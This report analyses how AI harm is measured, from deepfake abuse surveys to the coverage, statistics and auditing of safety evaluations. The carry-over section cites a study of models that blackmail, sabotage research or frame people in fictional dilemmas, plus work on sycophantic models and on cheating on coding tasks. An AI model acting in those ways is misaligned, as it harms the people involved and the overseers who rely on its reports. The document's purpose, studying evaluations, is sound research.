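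### What people admit to doing

Surveys can also ask about perpetration, which can reveal abuse that victims don't know about. In the ten-country survey, 1.8 percent of respondents admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake pornographic video. A later survey by the same research group, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026), asked 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US about AI-made images as well as videos, and 3.2 percent admitted at least one of the three acts. The details that follow come from *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026), a summary for the psychology news site PsyPost.

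The rate was 6.1 percent in the UK, 3.5 percent in Australia and 2.6 percent in the US. With about 2,400 respondents in each country, a simple average would be 4.1 percent. The published figure is 3.2 percent, probably because the researchers weighted each country by population, as they did in the earlier survey, and the US has the most people.

Australia and the US took part in both surveys. The rate rose from 2.4 to 3.5 percent in Australia and was 2.6 percent both times in the US. The unchanged US rate is surprising because the later survey also counted still images, which should have raised the rate even if nobody's behaviour had changed. However, the surveys used different companies' panels, and with a sample of this size the later US figure could be off by more than half a percentage point. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of a trend in either direction.

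The UK figure of 6.1 percent is hard to reconcile with other British surveys. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that in a nationally representative survey of 1,700 people by the consultancy Crest Advisory, 5 percent had ever created a deepfake of any kind, including humorous and political ones. It would be odd if more people had abused others with sexual deepfakes than had made any deepfake. *Behind the Deepfake* puts the share who had made one at 8 percent. The 6.1 percent is higher than Crest's figure partly because it includes people who shared or threatened to share images that someone else made. Sampling error could also explain the gap, since the two figures each have a margin of about one percentage point.

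| Survey | What it counted | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Three countries, 2019 | Victims of deepfake or altered images | 14.1% |
| Ten countries, 2023 | People with an altered sexual image made of them | 8.0% |
| Ten countries, 2023 | Victims of deepfake pornographic videos | 2.2% |
| Ten countries, 2023 | People who made, shared or threatened to share such videos | 1.8% |
| Three countries, published 2026 | People who made, shared or threatened to share AI sexual images or videos | 3.2% |
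| UK, Crest Advisory | People who had made a deepfake of any kind | 5% |

Perpetrators have reason to conceal what they did, so these rates are more likely to be too low than too high. People may also be wrong about whether they used AI. In the later three-country survey, another 1.4 percent said they had made, shared or threatened to share altered sexual images without AI, and 0.5 percent weren't sure whether AI was involved. The questions covered only victims over 18, so an adult who made fake nudes of a child could truthfully answer no.

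One person with an app can make images of many people, so the number of perpetrators is a poor measure of the number of victims. *Behind the Deepfake* cites news reports that users of apps such as Telegram had generated fake nudes of more than 680,000 women. An incident database could reasonably record all of this as a single entry.

Far more people look at these images than make them. In the later survey, 18 percent of respondents had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes (29 percent of men and 8 percent of women). In the earlier ten-country survey, 6.2 percent had watched deepfake pornography of celebrities and 2.9 percent had watched it of ordinary people. But only the 28 percent of respondents who already knew at least a little about deepfake pornography were asked that question, and everyone else was counted as not having watched any.

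### Partners, classmates and strangers

In surveys that covered the relationship between perpetrator and victim, the results resemble those of surveys on violence against women. Perpetrators in the later three-country survey most often targeted current or former sexual partners. In the ten-country survey, most victims of image-based sexual abuse knew the perpetrator, and almost half named a current or former partner. Women named a current partner more often than men did (23.6 percent versus 15.2 percent).

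The ten-country figures cover every form of image-based abuse, not just AI images. A partner has far more opportunity than a stranger to film someone secretly or keep a picture she sent him. Deepfakes remove that advantage, since anyone with an ordinary photo of a person can make one, so the share of strangers could be higher for AI images. Respondents also described only their most significant experience, which would raise the partners' share if abuse by a partner hurts more than abuse by a stranger. The later survey avoids both problems because it asked perpetrators about their targets, but it depends on their honesty.

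The motives of people who made or shared the images don't fit the usual picture of an attacker well. Creators most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and sharers most often called it fun or a joke. Only 22 percent of creators and 26 percent of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Money motivated 12 percent of creators and 20 percent of sharers. These answers may be excuses, but a safety test written around blackmail and revenge would leave out a teenager or a boyfriend who thinks he is just trying out new technology.

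Famous victims of deepfakes get more attention, and whether they deserve it depends on whether we count views or victims. More people have watched deepfakes of celebrities than of anyone else, so celebrities may well account for most views. But there are so few celebrities that they can make up only a tiny fraction of the millions of victims implied by the ten-country survey.

So little of this reaches the case records partly because many victims never formally report it. Among victims of image-based abuse, 38.8 percent had contacted the police, an online safety agency, or a website or search engine. Another 14.3 percent had only told someone they knew, 30.9 percent had told nobody, and the rest preferred not to say. A record of every formal report would still miss at least 45 percent of victims, and the press hears about only a fraction of those reports. Victims most often responded by confronting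 the perpetrator, which makes sense when he is a partner or an ex but creates no record.

### Why the figures have no common total

Unlike figures on violent crime, these sources cannot be added together and divided by what evaluation suites cover, because they use different units. Jiao and colleagues count incidents, Anthropic counts operations and banned accounts, and the surveys count people over their adult lives. Almendralejo is one incident with several victims, none of whom could have appeared in an adult survey. The Russian espionage operation is one case with hundreds of thousands of stolen identity records, and no survey of deepfakes would detect it.

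Even if all these sources counted victims, they would leave large gaps. An adult who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice and recovered a week later would probably appear in none of them. The patient might not know that the advice was to blame, and no journalist or threat analyst would have a reason to investigate. Researchers could ask about such cases in a survey, but respondents would have to realize that they had been harmed and that AI had contributed.

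That second difficulty rarely arises in crime surveys. If a husband hits his wife, the assault is the harm, and nobody needs to estimate what would have happened without him. With AI, some of the harm would have occurred anyway. The people who altered sexual images without AI show that a determined perpetrator has other means, and a partner who makes a deepfake might otherwise have shared a real photograph. These surveys measure only how many people were harmed with the help of AI, which is more than the number harmed because of it.

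## Whether the survey bias carries over to AI tests

The survey bias can carry over to what readers conclude from an AI safety test about how much harm a model does, but not to the test score. A crime survey counts events that happened to people, so its total falls when it leaves out attacks by husbands. A safety test measures how often a model fails on prompts that testers chose. Leaving out medical advice can raise, lower or not change that failure rate, depending on whether the model fails more or less often on medical prompts than on the others.

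### From a failure rate to an amount of harm

The harm a model does in one category, over a year for example, is the product of three quantities:

harm = requests × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm

An evaluation suite estimates only how often a model fails, and only in the categories it tests. If a developer tests its model on requests for help with hacking but not on questions about medication, the results give no estimate of the model's failure rate on medication questions.

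| | Hacking (tested) | Medication (untested) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failures | 100 | 50,000 |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 10% | 1% |
| People harmed | 10 | 500 |

Medication questions, the untested category, have a lower failure rate but account for fifty times the harm. If the developer doubled the suite by adding medication questions, the overall failure rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, making the model look safer. Adding a missing category to a crime survey, by contrast, can only raise the total.

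As with a survey limited to strangers, the undercount occurs only when someone takes the 1 percent score as a measure of total harm and counts 10 people instead of 510. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety evaluations to laboratory experiments, whose results can be valid without supporting a broader claim. For example, a model that spots errors planted in published lab protocols may still be unable to help someone fix a failed experiment.

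Yu and colleagues propose multiplying failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs, and tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. They took refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and category frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In the table, every response that isn't a refusal counts as a failure, and the last column is the product of the other two.

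| Category | Failure rate | Share of real use | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The model failed most often on violence, but sexual content would produce about six times as many failures because people ask for it more. The figures Yu and colleagues report, about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, don't follow from their own inputs. The calculation assumes that real requests in a category are as harmful as the benchmark's prompts, which is especially doubtful for sexual content. It also leaves out the chance that a failure causes harm, so eleven bad answers about self-harm could matter more than thousands of explicit stories.

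That chance is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that red-team exercises end once harmful content appears, so these exercises don't show whether anyone could act on the content or could have found it with a web search. They want researchers to compare people using ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people using the AI. Their main measure divides people's performance with the AI by their performance without it.

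This ratio measures how much the AI adds to someone's ability, but it can't replace the missing quantity. If a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 to 5 in 100,000, the ratio is 5. If it raises a fraudster's chance of success from 20 to 30 percent, the ratio is 1.5, but the model adds 2,500 times as many successes per attempt. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build real weapons, so they have to use safe stand-in tasks, which may be poor predictors of the dangerous ones.

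### Rare catastrophes and common injuries

Defenders of narrow suites can object that the number of people harmed is the wrong measure, because these suites aim at rare but very severe harms. The formula can account for this by multiplying each category by a severity weight. If one hacking harm is as bad as 100 medication injuries, the 10 hacking harms in the example count as 1,000 and outweigh the 500 injuries. The ranking reverses whenever one hacking harm counts as more than 50 injuries.

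For catastrophes, the ranking may depend on a probability that nobody can measure and on which experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Suppose that 1,000 people a year ask a model for help in starting an epidemic, that it helps one of them, and that an epidemic would be as bad as a million medication injuries. If that help has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic, the expected harm equals 1,000 injuries, twice the medication total. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm equals 100 injuries, a fifth of that total.

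Severity can be a good reason to test first whether a model helps with weapons, but the result still doesn't measure total harm, because the 500 medication injuries happen however well the model handles weapons. Bengio and colleagues justify their narrow scope differently. They argue that uncertainty about frontier risks makes careful analysis especially valuable, and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover broader concerns. This is an argument for dividing up the work, and it doesn't depend on frontier risks causing most of the harm.

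### What a clean result can prove

A developer also needs stronger evidence to rule out a catastrophe than a nuisance. Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a test provides when the model passes every prompt in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

If a model fails on a share p of prompts like those in the test, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the failure rate at which the model would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n. For AdvBench, a widely used benchmark with 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174 prompts.

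The table gives the chance that a model passes every prompt despite the failure rate in the first column.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. It would almost certainly expose a model that fails once in 100 prompts, but a model that fails once in 10,000 would pass it about four times out of five.

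Kaur also works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Compare two possibilities: the model fails at rate p, or it fails at half that rate. The clean result multiplies the odds of the worse possibility by

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

After 520 clean prompts, those odds fall by a factor of about 14 if p is 1 percent, which is strong evidence, but by less than 3 percent if p is 1 in 10,000. Reducing them tenfold takes 458 clean prompts at the higher p and 46,049 at the lower. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean prompts would not halve the odds.

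How far testing should lower the odds that a model is dangerous depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator might consider releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. If the odds start even, that regulator should want them to fall by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts without a failure if the worrying failure rate is 1 percent, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

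Benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about frequent failures, but far too little about rare catastrophic ones. "Frequent" describes how often the model fails on test prompts, not how many people it hurts. In the invented example, 520 medication questions would have a 93 percent chance of exposing at least one failure if the grader could recognise a dangerous answer. Many everyday harms may be missing from test suites even though testing for them would take little effort. But a model could pass all 520 questions and still fail on 0.57 percent of 10 million requests, or about 57,000 times.

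Real benchmarks provide less evidence than their size suggests because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones.

Skilled attackers can test a model much more effectively than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose, using Kaur's hypothetical rates, that an expert team would break a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and an acceptably safe one 10 percent of the time. If the team tried and failed to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous would fall by a factor of nine. If the worrying failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. To measure the 90 percent rate, a developer would have to try the team on a model known to be dangerous,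 and developers almost never publish such results. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many messages the team sends, because each message depends on the replies before it.

### How test prompts differ from real requests

These bounds apply only to requests like those in the test. A model could pass every hacking prompt and fail every medication question, and adding more hacking prompts would not rule that out. To see how much benchmarks differ from ordinary use, Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could settle this.

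AI tests could overstate harm, because testers try to make the model fail and most users don't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an *attack success rate* can exaggerate how often attacks work. The rate is usually the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves, sometimes after hundreds of attempts, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89 percent of goals with 392 attempts at each, while an older one succeeded on 31 percent with one attempt at each. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

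Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a setting that makes the model's output more random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. An earlier study that sampled one response to each of the same requests had reported 31 percent.

The right success rate to use in the formula depends on who is using the AI. A criminal who wants working malware can try 392 times and keep the best result, so a success rate over many attempts may be the right measure for hacking. A patient usually asks about a dose once and acts on the answer, so the single-attempt rate is right for medication. A suite that reports only one of these rates will give the wrong figure for some categories, even if it covers them all.

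Mistakes about what counts as harmful add further error. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a company's rules would forbid. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The AI models that usually grade responses also make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent will have a measured failure rate of about 1.5 percent. False reports inflate crime survey estimates of rare crimes in the same way. A grader can also make two equally safe models look different. In one constructed example, the grader is right 80 percent of the time about both models and attacks on both succeed half the time, but the measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent.

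Overestimating harm in the tested category doesn't make up for leaving out harm in others. If the true failure rate for hacking is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, hacking harms one person instead of ten, but medication still harms 500.

Tests can also make models look safer in ordinary use than they are. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. Bengio and colleagues also warn that red teams often miss faults, especially when they have little time or access, so a red team's failure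 to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low.

### Whether safety training reaches untested harms

Leaving harms out of a test would matter less if a model that learned to handle the tested harms safely also became safer on the untested ones. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) looked for a related carry-over, from English to other languages. Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small openly available model, 100 HarmBench requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He then dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text because the model could recite English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, a difference that reflects ability more than safety.

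On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe responses in English. In the other languages, it gave between five and eight each, or 35 out of 375 in total (9.3 percent). Most of these came from requests embedded in a longer scenario. Outside English, the model responded unsafely to 19 percent of embedded requests, compared with 4 percent of direct requests.

The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A program translated the requests, and a small AI model labelled the responses. Using a second translation program changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, but nobody checked the labels. The 24 percent rate for Yoruba requests with a longer scenario is based on six responses that no Yoruba speaker has read. Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013 from a test that treats the 375 results as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests in five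 translations. English had no failures in 75 requests, but its true failure rate could still be nearly 4 percent.

The probe could support either side. The model responded safely about nine times out of ten in languages that probably made up little of its safety training, which suggests that most of the training carried over. But some of those responses may have been safe only because the model couldn't write anything useful in the language. More importantly, the probe tests the same harms in different languages, so it can't show whether a model that refuses to help with hacking also gives safe advice about medication.

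Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did vary the type of harm in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They began with a version of Mistral 7B, another small model, that they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90 percent of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained some copies on 500 safe responses to many kinds of harmful request, and others on 500 safe responses about either harassment or illegal acts. They removed examples that overlapped with the categories they planned to test, such as weapons.

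The narrow training carried over to other harms. Even the worst of the narrowly trained copies gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original. Roughly a third or more of its responses were still unsafe, and copies with broad training did better. This is good evidence that narrow training partly carries over, although a small model with no previous safety training has more room to improve than a current commercial one. The tests also consisted only of requests that a model should refuse. Learning to refuse one kind of crime may help a model refuse another, but it may not teach the model to recognise a dangerous dose.

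In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found broader carry-over in research at OpenAI. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the added conversations concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. A version trained without any health or science conversations also gave better health advice, which is closer to the carry-over needed in the medication example.

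Other results suggest that developers can improve a test score without making the model much safer elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studies fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on similar dilemmas, with good reasoning in the example responses, cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22 percent to about 3 percent, and more data brought it to about 1 percent. But the training didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes problems harder to detect without removing many of them.

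They got a similar improvement on the dilemmas from a much smaller and very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice. That training also improved results on the broader audit. Carry-over may therefore depend on whether training teaches general principles or the right response to a familiar situation. But teaching principles doesn't always work. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems partway through its training. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic tests of conversations and computer tasks.

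Even if training carries over, a model's score on one evaluation may poorly predict its score on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many evaluations and found an average correlation of 0.107 between the rankings. That is higher than chance would produce, but far too low to predict models' ranking on one harm from their ranking on another. Li and colleagues found similarly low agreement across their four agent benchmarks.

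In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain 81 AI models' responses to HarmBench. They fitted statistical models to most of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The best statistical model with one general tendency had a prediction error of 0.322, while one with a separate tendency for each of seven kinds of harm had an error of 0.255. This suggests that refusal is more than one trait, but it isn't strong evidence that the kind of harm matters, because dividing the requests into just three formats (direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text) worked almost as well, with an error of 0.258. Both divisions put copyright requests in their own group, and Gaikwad's lyrics suggest that those requests partly measure ability.

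Refusal rates vary widely between harms. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined around 95 percent of requests about violent crime, 91 percent of those about suicide and self-harm, and 47 percent of those for specialised advice, such as medical or financial questions. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault when the request is for advice. Models also don't always refuse most often on the best-known dangers. Some versions of Claude Opus 4.6 declined only half of the requests about weapons of mass destruction. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tested AI assistants that take in sound and images, counted unsafe responses instead of refusals. For most models, unsafe responses were more common than average for privacy and psychological harms, and less common for physical and financial ones. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low overall rate of unsafe responses but did disproportionately badly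 on psychological harm.

Scores for less clear-cut harms may also be less trustworthy. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found they measured concrete harms reasonably well, but often failed to measure what they claimed when the harm depended on values or context. Harm from a medication answer that is safe for one patient and dangerous for another may well be of the second kind.

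Better carry-over would reduce harm in untested categories, but it would have to be very strong to close a gap like the one in the invented example. There, the model already fails half as often on medication requests, which nobody is testing, as on hacking requests. To harm only ten people through its medication advice, it would have to fail on 0.01 percent of those requests instead of 0.5 percent, a fiftyfold improvement.

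## How to audit an evaluation's coverage

An audit can show how much of a model's use, and of the known harm, a developer's tests leave out. Hacking tests, for example, don't measure how the model handles medication questions. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, Solanke (2026) recommends coverage audits for any test suite used to support a claim about deployment. Solanke would check whether the tests are mostly in one language, whether anyone maintains them, whether they repeat the same failures and whether their scores are comparable. To find an undercount, an auditor also has to know how much harm falls into each category, which takes five steps.

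| Step | Input | Output | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The developer's safety statements | A sentence naming the people, the harm and the period | The developer can shrink the claim to fit the tests |
| 2. Choose reference lists | Published risk taxonomies, legal codes | Two or more lists of harm categories | Lists borrow from one another and share gaps |
| 3. Sort the test items | Every prompt or task in the suite | Number of items in each category | People disagree about where items belong |
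| 4. Weight the categories | Usage data, case records, surveys, expert ratings | Each category's share of requests, observed harm and severity | Case records favour salient harms, and experts have to guess |
| 5. Report the tested share | The results of steps 3 and 4 | Weighted coverage, exclusions and worst-case bounds | The bounds are often very wide |

### Stating the claim

An auditor can't check a claim that a model is safe unless it specifies who might be hurt, how and how often. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for questions about AI incidents that also works for safety claims. A claim in this form specifies the people at risk, what exposes them, the event to count and the period. An example might be that each year, fewer than one in 10,000 adults who ask a chatbot about their medication get an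 answer that could injure them. A hacking test suite covers none of that claim, though it could fully cover one about how often the model helps people break into computer networks.

A developer could therefore reach full coverage by narrowing its claim to what it has tested. The auditor should compare the claim with the developer's advertising, because customers will take a phrase like "our safest model yet" to cover more than hacking.

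### Choosing reference lists

Next, the auditor needs a list of harms written by someone other than the test designers. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published frameworks. Version 4 has more than 1,700 risks in seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The industry group MLCommons uses a much shorter list for its AILuminate safety benchmark. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists 12 hazards for version 1.0. Five concern crimes or weapons: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons. The other seven are hate, defamation, sexual content, self-harm and suicide, privacy, intellectual property, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and money.

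The table shows where five harms would probably go in each list. The MIT column follows the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Harm | MIT subdomain | AILuminate hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a bioweapon | Cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Wrong advice about a dose | False information, or overreliance and unsafe use | Specialised advice |
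| Fake nudes of a classmate | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Child sexual exploitation |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Overreliance and unsafe use | None |
| A husband tracking his wife's phone | No clear place | Privacy, or non-violent crimes |

MIT's list of harms is longer than AILuminate's, but it isn't always more detailed. Its fraud subdomain includes humiliating and sexual imagery, so a suite with 500 scam prompts and nothing on fake nudes would appear to cover both. A husband who uses AI to spy on his wife is even easier to miss, because MIT's privacy subdomain concerns AI systems that leak or infer personal data, and its surveillance subdomain concerns large-scale operations. AILuminate has gaps because each of its tests is a single message and reply. MLCommons therefore leaves out hazards that need repeated interaction, and gives bias as an example.

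Risk taxonomies vary widely in length. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* describes 26 older ones, including one for Meta's Llama 2 with three risk categories and one for an early Anthropic red-teaming project with 20. MIT CSAIL reported that even the most thorough framework in the first version of the MIT repository, compiled in 2024, missed about 30 percent of the risks found across all the frameworks.

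A second list helps most if it comes from a different kind of source. Most frameworks record what experts worry about, but two of the nine that MIT added in version 4 are based on real events, one on 499 incidents involving generative AI and the other on 135 involving chatbots. A criminal code is another useful check. Many countries make stalking a separate offence, so an auditor who went through their codes would find the husband's case.

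### Sorting the test items

The auditor then assigns every prompt or task to a category on each list. Large suites have too many items for people to read, so an AI model usually does most of the sorting and people check a sample. A purely random sample is a poor check on rare categories. For example, only 17 of the 194,955 questions that Prandi and colleagues classified were about weapons. It is better to check a fixed number of items from every category, say 30, along with items that mention a rare subject but that the model put in a different category.

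People also disagree with one another. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. They classified incidents rather than test prompts, but an auditor has to make similar judgements about both.

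The same pilot compared eight AI models' labels with those the reviewers settled on after discussion. On the EU risk levels, four models initially agreed with the reviewers' labels less than expected by chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other on all five classification schemes. That result is weaker than it sounds, because an agreement of 0.31 is easy to match and the researchers scored the model on the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions. They plan to hold back some incidents for a fairer test.

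Where labels are this uncertain, the auditor can calculate coverage separately with each reviewer's labels and publish both figures. The auditor should also record what counts as a failure for each item. Solanke found that a "safety score" can mean that a model never revealed forbidden information, or that it did well on a weighted scale of medical safety. Averaging these two kinds of score would give a failure rate with no clear meaning.

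### Weighting the categories

Counting the categories an evaluation covers gives weapons and rude jokes equal weight. To measure coverage better, the auditor needs each category's share of requests, observed harm and severity.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* is a convenient starting point for observed harm, because it sorts 1,600 reported incidents into the repository's subdomains. The initiative warns of sampling bias and calls the patterns indicative. The subdomains' shares of incidents also change quickly. According to the initiative's *incident timeline*, the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, so weights from 2021 would now overstate the coverage of a suite without fraud tests.

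Mengesha and colleagues attribute the bias in such records to six successive filters. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass that record to someone who reports it. The report then has to be picked up by a database and judged to be within its scope. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database. A fatal robotaxi crash would pass nearly all of the filters easily, but the harm from a credit model that penalises certain postcodes may never be detected.

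The unit of counting can matter more than the number of entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual cases, so nearly all the increase must come from a few entries that cover many people. Three others report safety tests in which a chatbot gave a harmful answer, so weights based on these entries partly reflect what testers chose to test.

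An audit needs separate weights for severity, because records of past events are weak evidence about catastrophes that haven't happened. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of the subdomains at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of something like democratic norms. The five risks with the most severe expected harm were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information.

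An auditor can't simply add these ratings up. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would mean an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but the categories overlap. A dangerous capability might cause harm through a cyberattack, for example, and adding the two ratings would count that disaster twice. No test suite can cover competitive dynamics and power centralisation, because they aren't things a model does in reply to a prompt. The auditor should list them separately as harms that need other kinds of evidence.

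Suppose a suite tests two of five harm categories, weapons and hacking, and leaves out fraud, medical advice and emotional dependence. Its coverage is 40 percent if every category counts equally, but weapons and hacking might account for 15 percent of recorded harm and 75 percent of harm weighted by severity. A developer that published only the 75 percent figure would be hiding most of the harm that has already happened, while publishing only the 15 percent figure would make a sensible set of catastrophe tests look negligent.

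### Reporting the tested share

With the weights settled, the auditor can work out how much the test results reveal about the model as a whole. Let C be the share of requests that fall in tested categories, p the failure rate there and q the unknown failure rate everywhere else. Then

overall failure rate = Cp + (1 − C)q

Since q is between 0 and 1, the overall rate is between Cp and Cp + (1 − C). If the suite covers 30 percent of requests and the model fails on 2 percent of the covered requests, the overall rate is between 0.6 and 70.6 percent.

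Adding prompts to the categories a developer already tests doesn't narrow the gap between the two bounds, which stays at 1 − C. A small random sample of the untested requests can narrow it substantially. If testers drew 300 requests at random from the untested 70 percent and found no failures, the usual 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate for that 70 percent would be about 1 percent. The upper bound on the overall failure rate would then drop from 70.6 to 1.3 percent.

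The same bounds show when a narrow suite can rank two models. Model A is certain to be safer overall only if its upper bound is below model B's lower bound. For that, B's tested failure rate must exceed A's by more than (1 − C)/C. When C is half or less, this ratio is at least 1, so no difference in tested failure rates can exceed it. Any ranking then depends on the assumption that untested failures follow the same pattern as tested ones.

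These bounds apply to the failure rate per request only if C is a share of requests. If C is weighted by severity, they apply to an average that counts the worst categories most heavily, which is useful for comparing models but not for counting victims.

The list of exclusions should give each missing category's weight and the reason the evaluation left it out. It should also show whether another team covers the category, since a harm missing from a developer's catastrophe framework may be covered in its system card.

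### Estimating what no source has seen

All these weights depend on harms that someone has recorded. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake from the few they catch, and auditors can sometimes use their methods on incident records.

The simplest is *capture-recapture*, which compares two incomplete lists. Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 200, and 100 incidents are in both. The second database contains half of the first one's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there must be 400 in total. In general, with n₁ and n₂ entries and m in common,

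estimated total = n₁n₂/m

The two databases together hold 300 different incidents, so the estimate is that both missed 100.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and journalists covered only 400. If each database picks up half of the news stories at random, each has 200 entries and they share 100, as before. The estimate is still 400, which is the number of incidents in the news. The 600 that journalists didn't cover don't affect it, and the true total is 2.5 times the estimate.

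This problem affects the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, since both depend mainly on news reports. An incident must pass the same early filters to reach either one, so comparing them can correct only for omissions that occur after a story is published. Dramatic incidents are also more likely to appear in both databases, which raises m and lowers the estimate further.

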